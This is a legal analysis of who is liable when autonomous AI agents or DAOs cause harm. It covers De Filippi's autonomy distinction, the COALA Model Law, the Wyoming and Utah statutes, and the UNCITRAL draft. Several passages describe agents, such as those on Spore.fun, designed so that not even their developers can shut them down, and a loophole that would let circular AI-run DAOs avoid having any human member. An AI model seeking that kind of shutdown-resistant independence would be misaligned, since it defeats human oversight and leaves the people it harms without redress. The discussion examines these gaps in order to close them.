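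Stolen bitcoins illustrate the difference. The theft is illegal, but whoever holds the key can spend the coins, and a court can freeze them only if they pass through an intermediary such as an exchange. The three authors see a harder problem when a program holds the coins with no human involved. Recognizing that arrangement would mean accepting software as an owner, which would change one of the law's basic assumptions about who can hold property, a kind of conflict they call a "fault line".

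The concept explains why the case is awkward, but not who should pay. A court could avoid deciding who owns the software by treating the robot's money as the property of whoever released the robot. The money would then have a legal owner, but the court would still need a way to access it.

### When the software also makes decisions

At the Harvard talk, De Filippi distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Decisional autonomy is the capacity to make choices, as when a self-driving car picks its route. Operational autonomy means that no one has to keep the system running and no operator can stop it. De Filippi said most AI systems had only decisional autonomy, because people or companies owned, controlled and maintained them. The original Plantoid has much more operational than decisional autonomy, since its contract runs by itself but donors make the artistic choice.

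De Filippi returned to the distinction on 3 July 2025 in *When operational autonomy of blockchains meets decisional autonomy of AI*, a 20-minute talk with Fatemeh Fannizadeh at the Ethereum conference EthCC. The abstract associates smart contracts with operational autonomy and AI with decisional autonomy. It proposes two speculative scenarios: autonomous blockchain systems that rely on AI models for decisions, and DAOs governed by blockchain-based AI models. The speakers expected "distinct and novel legal challenges" from the combination, but the abstract does not specify them.

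If the care robot followed a fixed list of doses, the person who released it could have read the list and foreseen the mistake. If it used AI but remained under a company's control, the company might not have predicted the dose but could at least switch the robot off. If it used AI and nobody controlled it, the person who released it could say that they neither foresaw the harm nor had the power to stop it. De Filippi and Wright asked in 2018 who should be responsible when an unpredictable machine commits a crime and no programmed rule led directly to it.

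Developers have since begun to build agents with some of these features. Hu and Rong describe how developers combine three technologies. A smart contract holds assets and coordinates payments. The AI model and its secret keys sit inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. A decentralized network provides the computer and pays its owner, who may be a stranger, in tokens.

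Agents on the platform Spore.fun issue their own tokens to raise money and can create further agents. Hu and Rong report that even the original developers cannot shut these agents down or obtain their keys. Truth Terminal, an AI agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Supporters launched a related cryptocurrency that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. But Truth Terminal reached its audience through the social network X, which could have suspended its account. Hu and Rong therefore treat independence as a matter of degree that depends on how well each part of the system resists interference.

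Hu and Rong call this resistance "sovereignty", which closely resembles De Filippi's operational autonomy. An agent may make elaborate decisions and still have an operator who can stop it, or it may follow simple rules on a system that no single party can stop. Hu and Rong argue that accountability disappears across the layers of the system. Cable companies do not answer for internet traffic, validators do not answer for smart contracts, and hardware owners cannot see what runs in the sealed part of the chip.

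*Sovereign Agents* summarizes their earlier work with a third researcher, Tay, which gave four reasons why regulation fails against such agents. The agents operate across borders, and their design resists outside control. Punishing the person who launched an agent may not stop it, and the agent itself has no legal personhood.

Hu and Rong's examples show that developers can make an agent very hard to stop, but they are less convincing as evidence that nobody could be made responsible. A hardware owner who cannot see what a customer is running has an excuse under today's rules, but lawmakers could require anyone renting out hardware on those terms to identify the customer or insure against harm. The agents also depend on people who sell electricity and chips.

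### Would legal personhood help?

De Filippi does not argue for or against legal personhood for AI agents as such in any of these works. In 2017, De Filippi asked whether DAOs should have legal personality. In the Slate article, De Filippi and Wright wrote that the law "may need to recognize" autonomous machines as persons if society did not ban them all. The two noted that a committee of the European Parliament had proposed "electronic personhood", which would let such machines sue and be sued. At the Harvard talk, De Filippi called the idea controversial, pointing out that a corporation at least has people associated with it, and asked whether there could be a way to handle liability without electronic personhood.

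De Filippi argued that a blockchain can already do part of what legal personhood does. A company needs personhood to own property separately from its shareholders, but a Plantoid's contract can hold and spend money without it. However, the contract gives the agent its own money without giving an injured person any way to claim it. Personhood would not solve that problem. De Filippi and Wright warned that even if a court could hold a care robot liable, it might be unable to make the code pay.

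The question became more urgent in 2026, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed legal recognition for companies run by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such companies could escape human oversight, as the Buenos Aires Herald reported in *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Milei answered that recognition would make them easier to regulate. In a reply on the website of Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación, he argued that a claim on a cheating AI's assets is better than no protection at all. That is a good argument for requiring an agent to hold assets, but personhood alone would not guarantee that it had any or that a court could reach them.

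Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personhood, but the law dealt with them through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may be able to act without any such person behind it. De Filippi and Wright had already shown why personhood might not be sufficient with their example of the robot's inaccessible money, but Rajagopalan's historical point also applies to agents that do not use a blockchain.

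Desai and Riedl (2026) also doubt that rules made for humans are the right starting point. They use the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to identify what might go wrong with AI agents, then look for solutions in software engineering. They emphasize client-server systems, in which a user's program sends requests to a server that can accept or refuse them. This suits agents that work through a company's servers, but would help less against an agent designed so that no company can block it.

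Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but humans own. They expect the AIs to protect the company and respond to the threat of liability, because it would hold the computing power and other resources the AIs need. Cowen and Pearson object that an untethered agent has no human owner to put on the register. They also ask whether a penalty on the company would affect the system that made the decision, since one agent might use several companies or abandon the one in trouble.

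Cowen and Pearson instead explore a rule that untethered agents must hold capital, though they present it as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation. An agent with money at stake might take fewer risks, and its victims could receive compensation. For this to work, the agent would need a lasting identity, assets that a court could seize, and a reason to value money. The rule is also circular, because an agent would have to obtain the capital before it could register, possibly by working outside the system or finding a lender.

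The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) examines registration, among other forms of legal infrastructure, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Cowen and Pearson explain Rajagopalan's model for it, which comes from the law of the sea. Ports and officials treat a ship without a registered nationality as suspect, and providers of computing power could likewise refuse to serve an unregistered agent. In *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, Broughel supports placing legal duties on computing and payment companies because the law may have nobody else to reach. An agent could still avoid these companies by using private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency, and Cowen and Pearson concede that registration would mostly catch agents already inclined to obey the law. Broughel replies that every regulatory system has this weakness and should be judged by whether it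 improves behaviour overall.

The care robot would be easier to stop than a program that can move between computers, because it needs electricity and spare parts. If suppliers were liable for serving unregistered machines, most would have a reason to refuse to serve the robot. Their refusal might stop it, but would not pay the hospital bill. Ana's father would have a better chance of compensation if registration had required the robot, before it treated anyone, to buy insurance or deposit money where a court could reach it.

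## Should a decentralized organization be a legal person?

Suppose the two hundred people who pooled their money to hire carpenters never registered their group. When Ben sues over unpaid work, the court needs a defendant. In most of the United States, people who run a business together for profit without registering it are partners, whether or not they meant to be. Each partner can be liable for all of the firm's debts, so Ben could seek the full amount from the richest member.

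Two federal courts in California have let claims of this kind go ahead. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a lending service sued after a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. The judge found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens, which carry votes, were partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), an investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued the DAO and four investment firms. The judge kept three of the firms in the case because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido, and dismissed the fourth. Both rulings came early, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither established that anyone was a partner. But the Lido ruling suggests that the active members a DAO depends on are the most exposed to liability.

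### The COALA Model Law

*Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Choi, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) proposes twenty articles for legislatures to adopt as national law. De Filippi is one of eleven named contributors, and the document does not credit individual articles, so its choices should be attributed to the group. The drafters describe unregistered DAOs as alegal and want states to change their legal categories to include these organizations.

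Article 2 makes a qualifying DAO a legal person. The DAO must pay its debts from its own assets, and a member's personal creditors cannot take those assets.

Article 3 defines a DAO as smart contracts on a public blockchain, with rules that let many actors coordinate. Its governance has to be decentralized technically but not necessarily in practice. A contract that a single account controls does not qualify, but a contract governed by tokens probably does, even if one holder could buy most of them. Members are those with governance rights, which excludes people who leave their tokens with an exchange. The drafters cite the Steem takeover, in which exchanges voted with their customers' deposits.

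Article 4 replaces state registration with eleven conditions. Five concern the software. It must run on a blockchain open to anyone, have a public address, be open source, pass a security review, and come with an interface that lets a layperson follow its transactions. The other six concern governance:

- by-laws that a layperson can understand
- technically decentralized governance
- at least one member at all times
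- a public way to contact the DAO
- a way to settle disputes among members
- a way to settle disputes with outsiders

A DAO becomes a legal person without anyone's approval if it meets all eleven requirements and announces that it does. The DAO avoids a filing, but its members are less certain of their legal position. Ben's lawyer could argue years later that the by-laws were never comprehensible, and that the members therefore never had limited liability. A state may set up an authority to confirm that a DAO complies, but the DAO does not have to seek confirmation.

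### Equivalence in place of registration

Two legal techniques support these conditions. Functional equivalence treats a new thing as satisfying an old rule because it does the same job as the thing the rule requires. Many countries already accept electronic documents in place of paper ones on this basis, and the drafters would also accept shares recorded on a blockchain. Regulatory equivalence depends instead on whether technology can achieve the rule's purpose in another way.

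Choi and colleagues concede that putting a contract on a blockchain is not functionally equivalent to entering a company in a register. They argue that it still achieves what registers are for, since anyone can verify that the DAO exists and read its record. They treat other parts of company law in a similar way:

| Usual requirement | Its purpose | What the Model Law accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unique company name | Telling companies apart | The DAO's public address |
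| Registered office | Delivering legal documents; settling which law applies | A contact channel open to all members; a dispute procedure |
| Minimum capital | Reassuring creditors | Assets that anyone can inspect |
| Articles of association | Setting out the rules | Code, with by-laws in plain language |

The argument works well for names and records. It is weaker for the register as a whole, because a company register usually also lists at least one director, whom a court can question, while a blockchain address doesn't identify anybody.

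The dispute procedure is the weakest substitute. The Model Law would give decisions from on-chain procedures the same status as international arbitration awards, but the drafters acknowledge that no such procedure met minimum standards of due process and that they did not expect one to soon. They propose warning outsiders in advance, on the principle of "participant beware". Ben could read the warning and turn down the job, but someone injured by a DAO's product may never have had that choice.

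### Duties, failures and forks

Company directors owe their company duties of loyalty and care. Under Article 15, developers and members of a DAO do not owe these duties merely because of their role. They can accept them, however, and a court can impose them after unconscionable conduct. The drafters reason that developers cannot force anyone to run new code. In the Tulip Trading case, the English Court of Appeal was less ready to rule out such duties.

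If a bug or an attack disables the DAO, as happened to TheDAO, members keep their protection. The people who deployed or upgraded the code can be liable if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

A fork in the underlying blockchain creates a problem that ordinary companies don't have. If the carpentry DAO owns a workshop and its blockchain splits in two, there are two copies of the DAO but only one workshop. By default, Article 16 gives the workshop to the copy on the chain that most of the network's validators accept. The DAO can instead publicly choose the other chain, or become two legal persons and divide its property.

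### A $100,000 award and a $60,000 treasury

Under Article 5, members owe only what they have committed to contribute, with two exceptions. Members remain liable for their own wrongful acts, and if the DAO refuses to obey a judgment, those who voted against complying must pay "in proportion to their share of governance rights". The drafters' summary also lists fraud as a ground for losing protection, but Article 5 has no separate clause on it.

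Suppose Ben wins $100,000 and the DAO has $60,000. If the DAO pays him all of it, Ben bears the $40,000 loss, and the members owe nothing beyond any contributions they promised but have not yet paid.

Now suppose Carla, who has 30% of the votes, and Dev, who has 25%, vote against paying. The other 198 members vote in favour but are outvoted, so the DAO refuses to pay. Carla and Dev are liable, though the amount is unclear. Article 5 refers to the payments ordered, which suggests they owe the full $100,000, but the commentary says that members do not owe what the DAO could not have paid, which suggests $60,000.

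| | DAO pays what it has | DAO refuses: share of $100,000 | DAO refuses: share of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla owes | $0 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Dev owes | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| The other 198 members owe | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben can collect | $60,000 from the DAO | $55,000 from Carla and Dev | $33,000 from Carla and Dev |

The DAO still owes the award after refusing, but if its code does not release the money, Ben is worse off than if it had complied. He would do better if "in proportion" meant that Carla and Dev split the whole $60,000, with Carla owing about $32,700 and Dev about $27,300.

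The rule may also be a weak deterrent. If Carla's tokens entitle her to 30% of the treasury, paying Ben would cost her $18,000. On the narrower reading, refusing would cost her the same amount, but only if Ben can find her. Members who abstain owe nothing, and if too few people vote for the result to count, the DAO might not pay even though nobody voted against it.

### Wyoming and other registered DAOs

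Wyoming took a more conventional route in 2021 by making the DAO a type of limited liability company. *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), a review for the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, lists the requirements. Someone must file articles with the Secretary of State, keep an agent in Wyoming who can receive legal documents, and put "DAO" or a similar label in the name. Software may manage the company only if its smart contracts can be updated. The law does not protect members of a DAO that never files.

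Choi and colleagues object that such laws make poor use of a technology that crosses borders. But registration gives Ben a clear defendant and somewhere to send his claim, and members know in advance that they are protected.

In 2024, Wyoming added a second form that does not require incorporation, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members and generally cannot distribute profits to them. The carpentry DAO has enough members, but it could not use this form if they expected a return on their money.

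Utah's 2023 DAO act draws directly on the Model Law, adopting many of its definitions and formation conditions. But it omits the Model Law's central proposal, recognition without registration, and requires the DAO to file with the state. Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, also requires a public blockchain and open-source code, but it licenses and registers each DAO.

### The United Nations draft

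UNCITRAL, as the commission is known, writes model laws that countries can adopt to make cross-border trade easier. In 2025, its members broadly supported exploring DAOs, and in December the UN General Assembly included further work on them among the commission's tasks. The commission's secretariat hired a consultant, Mariana de la Roche Wills, who prepared the May 2026 review and a first draft of a model law.

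The review devotes a chapter to COALA's work and uses it as a baseline for comparing national laws. It praises the treatment of functional equivalence but misdescribes parts of the text. For example, one passage says the COALA law avoids defining DAOs as legal persons, although Article 2 defines them that way.

The UN draft is less ambitious. It would let each country decide how DAOs are formed, and would specify when other countries must recognize them. A DAO would need accessible founding documents, decision-making that outsiders can verify, and a way to receive legal communications. It could then make contracts, hold assets and appear in court, even if its home country did not call it a legal person. Unregistered DAOs could qualify if they showed enough continuity and accountability, but the draft does not define those terms further.

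The draft also omits COALA's rule about members who vote against paying. Carla and Dev would be protected unless Ben proved that the DAO was run for fraud, or that someone had abused the separation of its assets to evade legal obligations. Either would be harder to prove than a vote on a public record. But if Ben succeeded, the draft would not limit Carla's liability to 30%.

The commission did not adopt the draft at its session in New York from 29 June to 10 July 2026. According to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), written by observers from a Russian legal research centre, members agreed that early international discussion was needed but decided to return to DAOs only after finishing other digital projects, because the working groups were busy. UNCITRAL's press release does not list DAOs among the areas of future work.

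### Creditors, anonymous members and enforcement

The Model Law's drafters expected critics to say that a DAO with little money could take large risks and leave its victims unpaid. They reply that minimum capital rules protect creditors poorly, since founders can pay the money in and soon withdraw it as a salary or loan. Anyone can inspect a DAO's assets, and a DAO may choose to buy insurance or keep a reserve. They also point out that multinational companies shift risk this way all the time.

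That is a reasonable answer for Ben, who can check the treasury before he starts work. It does little for accident victims, who do not choose their debtor, and the drafters admit that insurance was prohibitively expensive. The treasury can also shrink before a judgment. Some DAOs let unhappy members leave at once with their share of the funds, a feature called "ragequit" that the drafters present as protection for minority members. Carla could then withdraw $18,000 on the day Ben files his claim. The drafters note that company law usually stops owners from withdrawing their share at will, but they leave exit rules to each DAO's by-laws.

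Anonymity is another difficulty, because Ben may know Carla only as a blockchain address. The drafters defend limited liability partly by arguing that creditors would struggle to pursue scattered members and might unfairly target whoever was rich or easy to reach. The same difficulty undermines their exception to limited liability for members who vote against paying. The Marshall Islands addresses this by requiring DAOs to report the name, passport details and blockchain address of anyone holding 25% or more, which would include both Carla and Dev.

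The drafters accept that nobody may be able to shut down a DAO's contracts, so they rely largely on incentives. Members want limited liability, and they risk losing some of it if the DAO refuses to pay. A court can also seize property off the blockchain, such as the workshop. Dubai's DIFC Courts, which serve the city's international financial centre, have proposed going further and enforcing rulings against digital assets themselves, as Essaid reported in *How Dubai's DIFC Courts want to bring justice to the blockchain* (2026). If code alone controls the treasury, such a ruling would meet the same obstacle as one against the care robot's money.

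### Could a DAO have no human members?

The Model Law's definitions rule out the simplest version of a DAO run by AI alone, although the law does not mention AI. A member must be a person or another DAO, and "person" means an individual, a company or another body of people. An AI agent holding governance tokens is none of these. If AI agents held all the tokens, the DAO would have no members and would not meet the requirements of Article 4.

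The definition leaves a gap, however, because one DAO can be a member of another. Two DAOs could hold each other's tokens while AI models made the decisions for both. Each would then have the one member that Article 4 requires, and no article requires either to have a human member, even indirectly. A company could also be a DAO's only member, even if an AI made all the company's decisions.

The drafters probably did not intend the circular arrangement. Their tax rule passes a DAO's gains from member to member until they reach someone who can be taxed, but in a closed loop the gains would never reach anyone taxable. A court could rely on this problem to refuse recognition. If it did recognize the pair and one DAO refused to pay Ben, the member liable for voting against payment would be the other DAO, and code controls that DAO's money too.

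The UN draft does not expressly require a human member either, and it attributes automated decisions to the DAO in the same way as human ones. Both texts lack a safeguard found in the Marshall Islands, where the registrar may dissolve a DAO that is no longer controlled by at least one natural person. Dissolution would end the DAO's legal status, but its smart contracts could keep running and holding money.
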